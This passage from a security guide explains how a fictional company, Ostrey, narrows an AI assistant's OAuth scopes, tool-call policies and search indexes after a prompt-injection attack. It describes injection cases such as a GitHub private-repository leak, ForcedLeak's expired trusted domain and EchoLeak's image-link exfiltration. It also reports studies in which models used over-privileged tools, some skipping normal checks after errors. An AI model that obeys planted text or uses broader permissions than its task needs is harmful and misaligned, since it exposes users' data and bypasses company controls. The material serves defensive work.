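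Microsoft rates permissions from 1 to 4 by privilege, but these ratings can fail to distinguish a broad permission from a narrow one. For an application that lists and creates OAuth grants, the two minimal choices are both rated 4, although Directory.ReadWrite.All reaches 355 endpoints and DelegatedPermissionGrant.ReadWrite.All reaches 11.

The number of endpoints isn't enough to identify the smallest scope either. Microsoft's permissions reference describes Directory.ReadWrite.All as broadly equivalent to a global administrator's access and recommends against using it. But the permission with 11 endpoints lets an application manage delegated grants for any interface, so a manipulated application might use it to approve more access.

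An application granted Directory.ReadWrite.All before December 2020 also received the Directory Writers directory role. Revoking the permission does not remove that role, so an administrator has to remove it separately.

Microsoft's ratings were the same for both minimal sets in 67.4% of the competing pairs for delegated permissions on work accounts, and in 74.4% of those for application permissions. This was also true of about 61% of the pairs in which one set clearly authorised more than the other. An administrator who relies on the ratings will often miss a large difference. For example, one minimal set for editing a message in a Teams channel authorises 6 operations, while another authorises 265.

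Xu compares sets of scopes on four measures: how many operations they authorise, how many of those change something, how many services they reach and whether they include administrative functions. Two of these measures gave opposite rankings for 28.7% of the competing pairs for Google, 23.4% for Microsoft's delegated permissions on work accounts and 15.7% for Microsoft's application permissions. Xu therefore recommends showing the alternatives to the person who approves the grant. At Ostrey, that person should see what the assistant could read and what it could change under each option.

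### What MiniScope's cost model decides

Software can calculate the smallest set of scopes. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) describes a research system that sits between an assistant and the services it uses. The assistant submits a plan, MiniScope works out which scopes the plan needs, and the user approves any new ones. The system then blocks calls outside the approved scopes.

Choosing the narrowest scope for each operation separately doesn't always give the best result, because different scopes can authorise the same operation. In Google Calendar, this is true of 24 of the 37 methods. Zhu and colleagues instead use an integer program, a type of optimisation problem in which the unknowns are whole numbers. Each scope v has a variable x(v), which is 1 if the program selects the scope and 0 if it doesn't. The program then has to

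minimise the sum of cost(v) · x(v) over all scopes,

on the condition that at least one selected scope covers each operation in the plan. The cost is based on the number of operations the scope authorises.

In the four-scope example, mail.read costs 2 and files.full costs 3, for a total of 5. The office.read scope costs 6, so the program selects the pair, which lets the assistant delete files. If deleting counted as three operations, the pair would cost 7 and the program would select office.read. The user sees only the selected set, not the read-only alternative. Zhu and colleagues allow for other cost models and leave the choice to further research.

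Adding up the number of operations each scope authorises can also produce a set that isn't minimal. Suppose a task needs operations 1 and 4. One scope authorises operations 1 to 3, another authorises 2 to 4, and a third authorises 1 to 5. The two smaller scopes together authorise only operations 1 to 4, but their total is 6 because operations 2 and 3 are counted twice. The program therefore selects the largest scope, whose total is 5, even though it also authorises operation 5. An administrator can avoid this by comparing which operations each combination authorises before comparing totals.

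MiniScope also treats scopes the user has already approved as fixed and calculates only which ones to add. That makes sense in daily use, but it would defeat a cleanup. If Ostrey entered its old grants as the starting point, MiniScope would keep them all, so the calculation has to start from an empty set.

Zhu and colleagues applied their method to connectors in ChatGPT and Claude in late 2025. They compared the scopes each connector requested with the smallest set that would support the actions it offered, and found six connectors that asked for too much:

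| Connector | Methods allowed by the requested scopes | Methods allowed by MiniScope's set |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Gmail | 50 | 32 |
| ChatGPT, Google Calendar | 12 | 5 |
| ChatGPT, Notion | 32 | 13 |
| ChatGPT, Dropbox | 44 | 25 |
| Claude, Google Drive | 45 | 27 |
| Claude, Notion | 32 | 29 |

ChatGPT's Gmail and Calendar connectors could only read data at the time, but the scopes they requested also allowed changing and deleting it. Claude's Google Drive connector made its extra scope optional. The vendors may have changed these requests since, so an administrator should compare the scopes on the current consent screen with the connector's current list of actions.

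### Letting a model choose

An administrator who asks an AI model which scopes to approve may not get the set that grants the least access. Xu tested six models from different companies on 285 Microsoft tasks. Each model had to choose the set that granted the least extra access from a shuffled list of the minimal sets and some larger ones. Over 1,708 decisions, the models chose a minimal set 99.0% of the time, but chose the set with the fewest operations only 74.1% of the time. In 22.1% of the decisions, another option was better on at least one of the four measures and no worse on the others.

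In a separate test, every option was minimal. When the models saw only the permission names, they chose the narrowest option in 54.6% of cases and the widest in 20.6%. When they also saw how many operations each option authorised, they chose the narrowest in 79.9%. Consent screens usually show administrators only the names too, so it is worth looking up those counts first.

Choosing scopes from a list is easier than drawing up the list. Zhu and colleagues gave five AI models a plan and the table of scopes and asked each for the smallest set the plan needed. On tasks that involved several applications, GPT 5's sets allowed an average of 12% more methods than MiniScope's, and Qwen 3's allowed more than twice as many. Newer models may do better, but ordinary software can already do this calculation exactly and quickly. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) reports that models often pick more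 powerful tools than they need, so the model that runs the assistant can't be relied on to limit itself either.

### Starting from a list of tasks

All these methods depend on knowing what the assistant is for. The most direct approach is to ask its users, translate each answer into operations, and look up the permissions for those operations in the vendor's table. In its table, Microsoft also marks the permission it recommends as the least privileged for each endpoint, which is a good place to start.

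Ostrey's administrator asks people in every department and collects eleven tasks. Nine only need the assistant to search and read, such as summarising the morning's mail or finding the current price of a part. One involves saving a draft reply in the mailbox, and another saving a summary as a file. Nobody mentions having the assistant send mail.

The combined scopes for all eleven tasks will be broader than any one task needs. Parkinson and colleagues give the example of a coding assistant connected to GitHub with an older type of access token. The assistant can use about 40 tools, including 16 that can write, in every repository its user can open. To summarise the open issues in one repository, it needs only two read tools and access to that repository. A token that could only read that repository would have prevented a reported attack in which planted text led an assistant to publish private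 repositories. But the user's next task may be to fix code, which requires write access.

A company can leave out rare tasks that need a lot of access, or give them a separate connection that is normally off. Parkinson and colleagues propose a more flexible arrangement, in which an assistant has little permanent access but can request more for a limited time. Each temporary permission uses up part of a budget, and uses more of it as the assistant gets closer to a forbidden combination of permissions. The system refuses any request that would complete such a combination. They haven't yet tested how well this works.

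Asking the user to approve each extension is simpler, but it offers less protection than it seems. Parkinson and colleagues cite a vendor whose users approved 93% of the permission prompts from its coding assistant. Many of those requests were probably reasonable, but people who approve almost everything may not notice the request that a stranger's email caused.

### Starting from the logs

Employees forget tasks, and some will list ones they have never done. Logs record what the assistant actually did. Cloud permission analysers use such logs to compare the permissions an account has with those it used over some period, then suggest removing the unused ones. This takes little work and often finds many permissions to remove, but after an injection it can lead to two serious mistakes.

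The logs include actions the attacker caused the assistant to take. If the assistant created a sharing link because planted text told it to, an analyser would count the permission to create links as used and recommend keeping it. The administrator should exclude from the analysis every call that followed the planted email in the affected conversation, including any that look ordinary. Calls caused by an earlier, unnoticed injection would still be in the data, so someone should also be able to name the task each permission is for.

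The logs also miss rare tasks. If a task recurs every P days and the log covers a shorter period of W days, starting at a random point in the cycle, the chance that the log misses the task is

1 − W/P

If a task is done every 90 days, the chance that a 30-day log contains no record of it is 1 − 30/90, or two in three. If the task comes up irregularly, but on average once every 90 days, the chance is about 72%.

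| How often the task occurs | Missed by a 30-day log | Missed by a 90-day log | Missed by a 180-day log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every 30 days | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Every 90 days | 67% | 0% | 0% |
| Every 365 days | 92% | 75% | 51% |

The risk grows with the number of rare tasks. If a company has four quarterly tasks that fall at unrelated times, a 30-day log has about a 1% chance of including all four. If they all fall at the end of the quarter, the log will usually include either all of them or none.

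According to Ostrey's logs for the previous 30 days, the assistant opened files on the SharePoint sites for price lists, product manuals, the staff handbook and finance. It opened the finance files only on the morning of the attack. The site for supplier contracts doesn't appear in the logs, because the purchasing team reviews contracts with the assistant once a quarter and last did so seven weeks ago. If the administrator had kept only the access the assistant had used in those 30 days, the assistant would have kept access to the finance files and lost access to the contracts.

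The administrator compares the task list with the log. The assistant keeps its access to the contracts because they are on the task list, even though they don't appear in the log. It loses access to the finance site, which appears in the log, because nobody can name a task that needs it. A mistaken removal is easier to discover than a mistaken approval, because an employee will complain about a failed request, while unnecessary access causes no trouble until somebody misuses it.

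### Ostrey's new permissions

Suppose Ostrey keeps its mail and files in Microsoft 365, and that each of the 260 grants contains four delegated permissions. The administrator looks up each one in Microsoft's reference:

| Current permission | What it allows | New permission |
|---|---|---|
| Mail.ReadWrite | Create, read, update and delete the user's mail | Mail.Read |
| Mail.Send | Send mail as the user | None |
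| Files.ReadWrite.All | Read, create, update and delete all files the user can access | Sites.Selected, with the right to read four sites |
| offline_access | Keep access when the user isn't using the application | offline_access |

Mail.Send is the easiest scope to remove, since none of the eleven tasks requires it. Without it, planted text can no longer make the assistant forward a message, although data could still leave in other ways, such as through an image link.

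Replacing Mail.ReadWrite with Mail.Read prevents planted text from making the assistant delete messages. The assistant also can't save drafts, but employees can copy the text from the chat instead, which takes a few seconds. A narrower permission, Mail.ReadBasic, leaves out the body and attachments of each message, so Ostrey's assistant couldn't use it to summarise mail. It also wouldn't be entirely safe, because subject lines can contain security codes.

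Saving a summary as a file doesn't justify write access to every file either. Microsoft offers Files.ReadWrite.AppFolder, which limits an application to its own folder, but the delegated version is still in preview. Ostrey decides that employees can save their own summaries.

Permission names can mislead. According to Microsoft, a name without an ending such as "All" or "Shared" normally refers to the signed-in user's own data. The delegated version of Mail.Read follows this rule, but the application version gives access to every mailbox in the organisation unless an administrator sets a policy limiting it to certain mailboxes. Files.Read.Selected is a poor fit for Ostrey despite its name, because it works only with an older Office feature for opening files, and Microsoft advises against using it to call Graph directly.

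Sites.Selected works differently from most permissions. With Files.Read.All, an application can read files as soon as somebody approves it. With Sites.Selected, it can't read anything until an administrator has also assigned it to a site. Microsoft describes three conditions, all of which have to be met:

1. Somebody has approved the Sites.Selected permission for the application in the directory.
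2. An administrator has given the application a role on the particular site. Ostrey chooses "read" from the four roles available.
3. The application's token includes the permission.

Ostrey uses the delegated version, so the assistant can open a file only if both the application and the employee have access to it. An employee who can't open the supplier contracts can't reach them through the assistant either.

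The software that assigns the sites needs Sites.FullControl.All, which covers every site in the organisation. Ostrey's administrator uses a separate tool for this and never gives the assistant that permission. Microsoft also offers similar permissions for single lists, folders and files, but assigning them stops those items from inheriting the site's permissions, and large numbers of exceptions can hit service limits.

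For the finance employee whose mailbox received the planted email, the live connector's reach changes as follows:

| What the assistant can do | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Read messages | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| Read files | 31,000 | 4,200 |
| Change or delete messages | 6,000 | 0 |
| Change or delete files | Up to 31,000 | 0 |
| Send mail | Yes | No |

The number of readable files falls by about 86%, and the finance folder is no longer readable. Comparing operations alone would miss this, because reading a file is the same operation on every site. Parkinson and colleagues define a permission as an operation on a particular resource. This definition is more useful for a cleanup because "read a price list" and "read the payroll" count as separate permissions.

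The mailbox figure doesn't change, because the assistant needs to read mail for several of its tasks and Microsoft has no permission that covers only the messages relevant to a question. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) argues that this is a basic limit of OAuth, because a scope covers a type of operation and can't be narrowed to what the user's task requires. To reduce the exposure of the 6,000 messages, Ostrey has to limit what the assistant does with them or keep some of them out of its reach by means other than scopes.

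Before rolling the change out to everyone, the administrator runs all eleven tasks from a test account. The two that save something should fail, and the other nine should work. The test is needed because a set of scopes that looks sufficient in the vendor's table may not be. Zhu and colleagues found, for example, that Mail.ReadWrite doesn't authorise everything that Mail.Read does, despite its name.

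### When the consent screen asks for everything

Customers often can't choose scopes individually. A user who connects an application to ChatGPT must approve every permission it requests. If they clear a box on Google's permission screen, ChatGPT reports that it needs all of them, and OpenAI tells the user to try again and click "Select all". The user can connect fewer Google services, such as Calendar without Gmail, but must still accept the full request for each one.

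An administrator has several alternatives, which protect against different things:

- *Connect fewer services.* This is the cleanest option where it is possible, because the token never includes the other service's scopes.
- *Edit the grant.* On Microsoft's platform, administrators can change which delegated permissions a grant contains. The assistant may stop working or request the missing permission at the next sign-in, so the administrator also has to prevent users from approving it.
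- *Register a separate application.* Some assistants let a customer create its own entry in the directory and choose the scopes. The company then has to maintain that entry and protect its secret.
- *Reduce what the account can open.* Approving a broad scope doesn't give the assistant more access than the connected account has. Removing an employee from a folder therefore works whatever the consent screen asked for, but it affects the employee too.
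- *Turn off actions in the assistant.* This can stop planted text from triggering a deletion, but the token still allows it, so the setting doesn't help if somebody steals the token.
- *Don't connect the service.* If the vendor insists on write access to all files for an assistant that only looks up prices, the company can reasonably refuse.

Ostrey's assistant supports separate registration, so the administrator creates an entry with Mail.Read, Sites.Selected and offline_access. If it didn't, Ostrey could connect only mail and have employees attach files by hand.

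Approving a smaller set of permissions doesn't cancel a larger one. Microsoft states that SharePoint honours any scope in the token it receives, so if Files.ReadWrite.All remained alongside Sites.Selected, the assistant could still open every file the employee can. The administrator therefore deletes all 260 old grants before approving the new entry for the same employees, then checks the permissions in a newly issued token.

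## Limiting which tools the assistant may call, and with what arguments

Ostrey's new grants stop its assistant from sending mail or changing files, but the assistant can still read all 6,000 messages in the finance employee's mailbox, because no scope covers only the messages needed to answer a question. Scopes also don't limit who receives a result or how often the assistant may repeat an operation. A company can set these limits on the tools instead, by checking each call and its *arguments*, which are the values the assistant fills in, such as a search term, a folder or a recipient.

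### What a scope leaves open

Microsoft's Mail.Send permission doesn't restrict recipients, so an assistant that can send a delivery reminder to a supplier can also send a copy of the payroll to a stranger.

The 2025 GitHub demonstration attack mentioned earlier exploited a similar gap. A coding assistant held one token that covered its user's public and private repositories. Outsiders can add text to a public repository, and the attacker added text containing instructions for the assistant, which then read the private repositories and published what it found. Each call was within the token's scopes, but the attack was visible in the arguments, which named repositories unrelated to the user's request. A rule that allowed only the repository the user had asked about would have stopped it.

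A check that examines each call separately can miss such an attack if the rule doesn't cover the repository. Parkinson and colleagues, who proposed the budget for temporary permissions, therefore want the system to record what kinds of data a session has touched. The record lasts until the session ends, even if the permission expires earlier, because the text the assistant has read stays in the model's input. A session that had read both outside text and private code could no longer publish anything.

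ForcedLeak, also from 2025, showed how a list of approved destinations can fail. It targeted Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for AI agents that work with customer records. Salesforce trusted certain web domains to receive data, and the registration of one had expired. An attacker could buy that domain and use planted text to make an agent send data there, and the destination check would allow it because the domain was still on the list.

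Ostrey runs into the same upkeep problem when its purchasing manager asks whether the assistant could email delivery reminders to the company's 60 regular suppliers. The administrator could approve Mail.Send and add a rule that allows only those 60 addresses. But somebody would have to remove an address whenever a supplier closed or gave up its domain, and nobody volunteers. Ostrey keeps sending disabled, and the purchasing staff paste the reminders into emails themselves.

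### Four ways to limit a tool

A company can limit whether the assistant sees a tool, whether it may call the tool at a given step, which arguments it may use and how much the tool returns. Ostrey sets one limit of each kind:

| Limit | Ostrey's rule | What planted text could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Hide "create ticket", which none of the eleven tasks needs | Misuse any tool that remains |
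| Step | The "summarise my mail" command can't open files | Make the assistant read other mail |
| Arguments | Mail searches go back 30 days | Make it read recent mail |
| Amount returned | At most 50 messages per question | Choose which 50 |

The second rule would have prevented the original attack, in which the assistant opened a finance folder while summarising mail.

When a tool is hidden from the model, the connector should also refuse calls to it, because models sometimes call tools that aren't on their list. In an October 2026 test of how models choose tools, Llama-3.1-8B did so in 96 of 544 tasks, often after an error.

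The limit on how much data the assistant may read has to apply to all the calls it makes to answer a question, combined. If Ostrey allowed 50 messages per call, planted text could make the assistant repeat the call 120 times and read the entire mailbox.

### Whether models limit themselves

A simpler approach than limiting the tools is to leave them all on and rely on the model to pick the least powerful one that works. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* tested whether eleven models do this, using 544 simulated tasks in eight fields, including databases, education and healthcare. Each task came with six tools, three with ordinary permissions and three with broader ones. To enrol a student in a course, for example, a model could use the normal registration tool or an administrator's tool that skips the checks. Two AI models and human reviewers confirmed that each tool could complete its task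 alone, so a model never needed the more powerful ones.

The researchers also made the first call to each ordinary tool fail with a temporary error, such as a brief service outage, but a second call would succeed. Each model had five turns, and the researchers counted a run as over-privileged if the model used a powerful tool before trying all three ordinary ones.

Six of the eleven models did this in more than 30% of the tasks. The rate was 64.9% for the small model Qwen3-8B and below 10% for GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Errors made the behavior more common. GPT-5.2 started with a powerful tool in only 5 tasks, but switched to one in 13 tasks after trying one ordinary tool and in 35 after trying two. The models went beyond what they needed even though none of these tasks involved an attacker.

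Training a model to refuse harmful requests doesn't reliably stop it from choosing tools with more permissions than it needs. One such method cut Qwen2.5-7B's score on a test of harmful behaviour from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its rate of over-privileged choices rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. An instruction to use the fewest permissions helped, but less so once tools started to fail. Training aimed at the problem worked better, lowering Qwen3-8B's rate from 64.9% to 27.0% with little change in its general abilities. The researchers tried this training only on small models, and customers of a hosted assistant usually can't retrain it.

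Customers who run their own connectors can, however, change the tool descriptions. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, added a label to each description, such as "administer, cost 9/10". In October 2026 they ran the same 544 tasks on eight models with the label, with a least-privilege instruction, with both and with neither. They also counted cases that the earlier study's measure leaves out, in which a model turned to a powerful tool after all three ordinary ones had failed once, although a second try would have worked.

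The table gives the share of tasks in which each of the five larger models used a powerful tool at any point.

| Model | Neither | Label | Instruction | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 87.3% | 76.5% | 69.1% | 57.0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 77.2% | 73.0% | 53.5% | 39.3% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 62.9% | 71.3% | 67.3% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16.0% | 9.7% | 4.8% | 2.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.9% | 5.9% | 2.0% | 3.3% |

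On most models, the label alone mainly delayed the switch to a powerful tool. By the earlier study's measure, it cut Qwen3.5-397B's rate from 38.4% to 19.1%, but the model usually tried each of the three ordinary tools once and then used a powerful one anyway. The instruction prevented more of these switches, perhaps because it told models to retry first. With both the label and the instruction, Qwen3.5-397B completed 51.1% of the tasks without a powerful tool, up from 18.8%.

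Claude's figures were low, but it also completed only 19.9% of the tasks without help, because it usually tried each ordinary tool once, then stopped and reported the errors. An employee may well prefer an unfinished task to an assistant that bypasses the company's checks.

As a control, Parkinson and colleagues tried labels that gave only a tool's typical response time, and these didn't reduce over-privileged choices on any model. When they replaced 30% of the privilege costs with random numbers, two smaller models still showed most of the benefit. So the labels don't have to be perfect. But because a model may also follow a label that an attacker has altered, the labels need to come from a source that planted text can't change.

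Both studies used simulated tools, and models released since GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 may do better. But even the best result in the table, 2.0%, is 11 tasks out of 544. Labels and instructions are easy to add and worth having, as long as something other than the model makes the final decision.

### Checking each call outside the model

Surapani and colleagues argue that the decision to allow a tool call should be made at the time of the call, since a valid credential isn't enough to justify it. AWS's *Secure agent tool usage* similarly recommends authorising every call against a written policy before it runs, and passing along the identities of both the agent and the user.

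*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that sits between the assistant and its tools and compares each call with a list of rules. A rule names a tool and sets conditions on its arguments. Rules that forbid a call take precedence over rules that allow it, and Progent blocks any call that no rule allows.

In their example, a user asks the assistant to do what an email from Alice says. The email asks for a summary of recent mail, posted to the user's own Slack account. Once the assistant has found the email and looked up the account, the policy is:

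| Tool | When Progent allows the call |
|---|---|
| Search mail | The sender is Alice and the subject is "TODOs for the week" |
| Get the user's Slack details | Always |
| Read mail | The call asks for the 20 most recent messages |
| Send a Slack message | The recipient is the user; any text |
| Any other tool | Never |

One of the 20 messages contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to an outside address. The assistant calls "send email", and Progent blocks the call because no rule allows that tool. Progent returns an error with an instruction to continue the user's task, and the assistant posts the summary. If the planted instruction had been to send a Slack message to a stranger instead, the condition on the recipient would have blocked it.

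Shi and colleagues tested Progent on two sets of simulated attacks. It reduced the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark with banking, travel, Slack and office tasks, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on Agent Security Bench, published in 2025. They report that the assistant still completed its real tasks about as often on both. Most of the attacks that still succeeded on the second benchmark used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones. Hand-written rules stopped these too.

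These results come from a version of GPT-4o released in August 2024, which is old for a language model and easy to manipulate. With Claude Sonnet 4, from 2025, only 6.8% of the AgentDojo attacks succeeded without any defence, and Progent reduced that to 0.5%. A company with a recent model should therefore expect a smaller absolute improvement than the one measured with GPT-4o.

Progent checks only tool calls, and *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises it for this. Rules on tools would not have stopped EchoLeak, in which the stolen data left through an image link in Copilot's answer. Progent also can't stop an attack that stays within what the task allows, such as text that persuades an assistant to recommend the attacker's hotel. Shi and colleagues left two attacks of that kind out of their AgentDojo tests.

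Developers can build Progent into an assistant. Customers who can't change the assistant can run Progent as a proxy that the assistant's calls pass through on their way to the MCP servers. The proxy can't check calls to the assistant's built-in tools, because those calls don't pass through it. If a hosted assistant doesn't let the customer redirect its connectors through the proxy, the administrator can only use the on-off switches in the assistant's console or write a connector with narrower tools.

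### Hiding tools and rewriting skills

Some systems limit which tools the model sees. Shi and colleagues compared Progent with a simple version of this approach, in which a model picks the tools a task needs before work starts and the software removes the rest. The simple version let more attacks through than Progent and interfered with more legitimate work, because it could only keep or remove a whole tool. *AgenTRIM* (Betser, Bose and colleagues, 2026) repeats the selection at each step, so that a tool the assistant needs at the end of a task isn't available throughout.

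*SkillScope* (Wu, Wang et al., 2026) examines *skills*, packages of instructions and code that teach an assistant a procedure. People download them from public marketplaces, and a skill can make an assistant do more than its user asked for. For example, one skill graphs the user's working hours but also has the assistant send the report to an outside Telegram account, along with network settings and traces of the user's command history.

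SkillScope finds such extras by running the skill twice on the same task, once intact and once without the suspicious action. It classes the action as excessive if the user's request doesn't cover it, or if the task succeeds without it. Of 68,312 public skills, 6,590 contained at least one excessive action. SkillScope then rewrites the skill so that the action happens only when the user's task calls for it. In a test on 95 skills, this reduced the number of times an excessive action occurred from 472 to 54.

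That test used GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, for the analysis and didn't measure resistance to planted text. Many of the new conditions are sentences in the skill's instructions, so they work only if the assistant's own model follows them, and in some of the 54 remaining cases it overlooked them. SkillScope is useful for cleaning up a skill before anyone installs it, but a company whose assistant reads strangers' mail still needs a check that doesn't depend on the model.

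### Rules drafted by a model

Nobody can write separate rules by hand for every question an employee might ask, so Progent has a language model draft them from the user's request before the assistant reads any outside data. On AgentDojo, these first rules alone reduced the attack success rate to 2.5%. But in the example with Alice's email, the assistant doesn't learn that it needs Slack until it reads the email, so the rules have to change in response to text that an attacker could have written.

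*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* warned in March 2026 that planted text could lead this update process to loosen the rules. The May 2026 version of Progent handles an update in four steps:

1. The model decides whether the latest call could require new rules, without seeing what the call returned.
2. If so, it reads the result and proposes a new policy.
3. A solver, which is ordinary software for checking logical conditions, compares the proposal with the current policy.
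4. If the proposal allows nothing new, Progent applies it. If it does, somebody has to approve it.

Let A(P) be the set of calls that a policy P allows. Progent applies a new policy P′ automatically only if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

so a proposal that removes a hundred permitted calls and adds one still needs approval. The model can't widen its own permissions, even if planted text has completely misled it.

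The condition doesn't guarantee that the remaining permissions are the right ones. Suppose somebody has approved a rule that lets the assistant message anyone on Slack, because the assistant doesn't yet know the user's account name. If planted text supplies the attacker's account name, the model may narrow the rule to that account. The solver accepts the change, since the old rule already allowed messages to that account. Whoever approves rules should be wary of any that leave the recipient open.

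Shi and colleagues also tested what happens if nobody reviews the proposals. The 1.0% and 3.9% figures come from their main experiments, in which the software approved every expansion, as a careless user might. They then planted text aimed at the model that drafts the rules, including an instruction to allow all tools, and attacks succeeded only slightly more often. This is encouraging, but it shows only that GPT-4o mostly resisted the attacks they tried. The solver offers no protection if every expansion goes through. Refusing all expansions was the safest automatic setting, but it would have stopped the task in Alice's email as soon as the assistant had read the email.

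Progent also lets a company write fixed rules that take priority over the rules drafted for each task. If Ostrey's fixed rules forbid "create ticket", no drafted rule can allow it.

### Approval prompts

The weak point of any approval step is the person who approves, as with the coding assistant whose users accepted almost every prompt. If an Ostrey employee asks the assistant ten questions a day and each takes five calls, approving every call would mean answering 50 prompts a day, and few people would read them all.

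In the AgentDojo tests, only 6% of Progent's policy updates needed approval. If every call led to one update, an Ostrey employee would get three prompts a day instead of 50. People are more likely to read three, though Shi and colleagues didn't test this on ordinary office staff. When a reviewer checked the first policy and every expansion, no attack succeeded. But the researchers assumed a reviewer with strong security awareness, who would always restrict who could be paid and would reject a malicious address, which a tired employee might not do.

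An approval prompt should show the tool and the recipient exactly as they appear in the call, because planted text may have influenced the model's own description of the action. An employee who asked for a summary can then see that an email to an unknown address has nothing to do with that request. If no employee should ever approve an action, the company should forbid it instead of asking for approval.

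### Legitimate work that the rules block

Strict rules also block legitimate work. When Wu and colleagues deleted the excessive actions from skills, the assistant could complete only 144 of 249 legitimate tasks. When they made the same actions conditional on the task, it completed all 249. An action that is excessive for one request can be essential for another, so making it conditional usually blocks less legitimate work than removing it.

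Blocking a call may also lead the model to try a more powerful tool, since models tend to do this after a call fails. The errors in those studies were temporary faults, not refusals, so blocked calls may not have the same effect. But a company that blocks "read file" for a folder should check that "download folder" doesn't get around the rule.

Ostrey tests its mail rules before it enforces them. The administrator takes the assistant's records for the previous 30 days, leaves out the conversation with the planted email, and checks the remaining calls against the rules. The rules would have blocked 156 of the 5,200 calls to the mail tools, or 3%. Most of the 156 came from purchasing staff looking for old correspondence with a particular supplier. The administrator changes the rules so that a search can go back further than 30 days if it names one of the 60 regular suppliers as the sender.

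Mail.Read still covers all 6,000 of the finance employee's messages, but the assistant can now fetch at most 50 per question. If the planted email is still there, each further question could expose another 50.

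## Narrowing what retrieval connectors and indexes can return

Ostrey has limited its live connector to four SharePoint sites, but the synced index still contains copies of 46,000 files from all 38 company sites, including files from the finance folder. If employees got the assistant back now, a planted email could lead it to the finance files through the index. The connector's new scopes wouldn't prevent this, because the index has its own connection to SharePoint and its own record of who may see each file.

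### Live search and synced indexes

In a live search, the source checks the user's permissions at the time of the search. If an administrator removes someone's access to a folder at 14:10, that person's live search at 14:11 should no longer return the folder's files.

With a synced index, the index software makes this check. Microsoft's synced connectors copy each item's content, details such as its title and address, and an access control list of who may open it. When somebody asks a question, Copilot shows only the items whose list includes that person. The list may be out of date if permissions have changed since the connector last updated it.

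Some connectors don't copy the source's permission list. Simpplr, which makes intranet software, tells customers that its search doesn't enforce the source's permissions for these connectors. Administrators should find out which kind of connector their company uses before relying on an index to keep anything private.

An index can also make a file easier to find than its owner intended. By default, Microsoft's Google Drive connector makes files that anyone can access in Google Drive visible to all of a company's Microsoft 365 users. According to Atlassian's *How Teamwork Graph connector permissions are kept in sync*, everyone on a site can likewise find an unrestricted document by searching in Rovo, Atlassian's assistant. Once a file shared with "anyone with the link" is in an index like these, colleagues may be able to find it by searching, although people who share files this way often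 assume that only those who receive the link will find the file.

### Why "only what the user could already open" isn't enough

An assistant usually shows people only what they could already open, as vendors often reassure customers. But many people can open far more than anyone intended, which goes unnoticed because they never look.

Microsoft's customers had this problem before Copilot with Delve, an earlier Office app that was good at bringing sensitive documents to users' attention. *How SharePoint Online Restricted Content Discovery Works* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2025) attributes the problem to careless permissions, usually set for a whole site, and describes Copilot as even better than Delve at finding such files. *Restricted SharePoint Search Limits Copilot Results* (Berry, 2024) likewise reports that some organisations found Copilot returning sensitive information because they hadn't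 properly limited who could see it.

Suppose someone at Ostrey saved a salary comparison on the 2023 office-move site, which all staff can open. An employee could find it by hand only by visiting a site they had no reason to visit and opening a file with an uninformative name. An assistant that searches the text of every file can find it when somebody asks what warehouse managers earn. An attacker can plant text that prompts the assistant to run the same search, without knowing that the site exists.

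Wide sharing also gives an attacker more chances. If only five people can open the salary file, the planted email has to reach one of them, but if everyone can open it, the email can reach any of the 260 employees who use the assistant and still work.

### Correcting permissions at the source

The administrator saves a copy of the current permissions before changing them, because the investigation depends on knowing what the assistant could read at the time of the attack. Microsoft recommends its SharePoint Advanced Management tools for finding sites with overshared or sensitive content, and for finding and removing sites nobody uses any more.

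At Ostrey, the reports list 11 sites that all staff can open and 640 sharing links that work for anyone in the company. The site owners confirm that five of the 11 should stay open, including those for price lists, product manuals and the staff handbook. On the other six, the administrator replaces "everyone" with a named group.

Links take longer to check because a link can expose one file on a site whose own permissions look correct. The administrator deletes the 470 links more than a year old and asks the people who created the other 170 whether they still need them. Afterward, the finance employee can open 19,000 files instead of 31,000.

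A corrected permission, unlike a search setting, also limits assistants that employees connected themselves and anyone who steals an employee's password. But making the correction depends on site owners, who may take weeks to reply. Microsoft offers several controls that reduce the exposure sooner.

### Microsoft's controls for SharePoint and Copilot

| Control | What it does | What stays reachable |
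|---|---|---|
| Restricted Content Discovery | Hides a site's files from company-wide search and from Copilot's search | Files that users open directly; searches within the site; everything in OneDrive |
| Restricted Access Control | Limits a site to chosen groups | Whatever members of those groups can open |
| Data loss prevention policy | Stops Copilot from processing files with a chosen sensitivity label | Unlabelled files; labelled files, through assistants that ignore the policy |
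| Restricted SharePoint Search (being retired) | Limits company-wide search to a list of up to 100 sites | Users' own files, files shared directly with them and files they have opened before |

Restricted Content Discovery is meant for use while a company corrects its permissions. It doesn't change the permissions itself. According to Microsoft's *Restrict discovery of SharePoint sites and content*, Copilot can still summarise a document that the user has open in Word. The files also stay in the search index, so investigators can still find them through eDiscovery.

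In July 2026, Microsoft removed the control's exception for files that a user had recently viewed, edited or shared (Microsoft, 2026). Office 365 for IT Pros' *Restricted Content Discovery Gets a Makeover* (2026) describes this as closing a corner case and says the effect is unlikely to be dramatic. The change may matter more after an injection, because an attacker who manipulates a finance employee's assistant is likely to want the files that employee uses every day. Microsoft's older documentation also listed an exception for files the user owns, which the July notice doesn't mention, so an administrator should test whether the assistant can still find one of those files.

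Restricted Access Control is stronger because people outside the chosen groups can't open the files. Microsoft (2026) says that since late July 2026 it has also removed the files from those people's search results. Ostrey applies it to the finance site, so only the finance team can open the site, even if somebody later creates a careless link.

In May 2026, Microsoft tested how these controls affected Copilot, ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. The testers asked each assistant to summarise a particular SharePoint file and included a link to it:

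- If the site had Restricted Content Discovery and the user hadn't recently used the file, none of the four could find it. Copilot could still work with it if the user had it open in an Office app.
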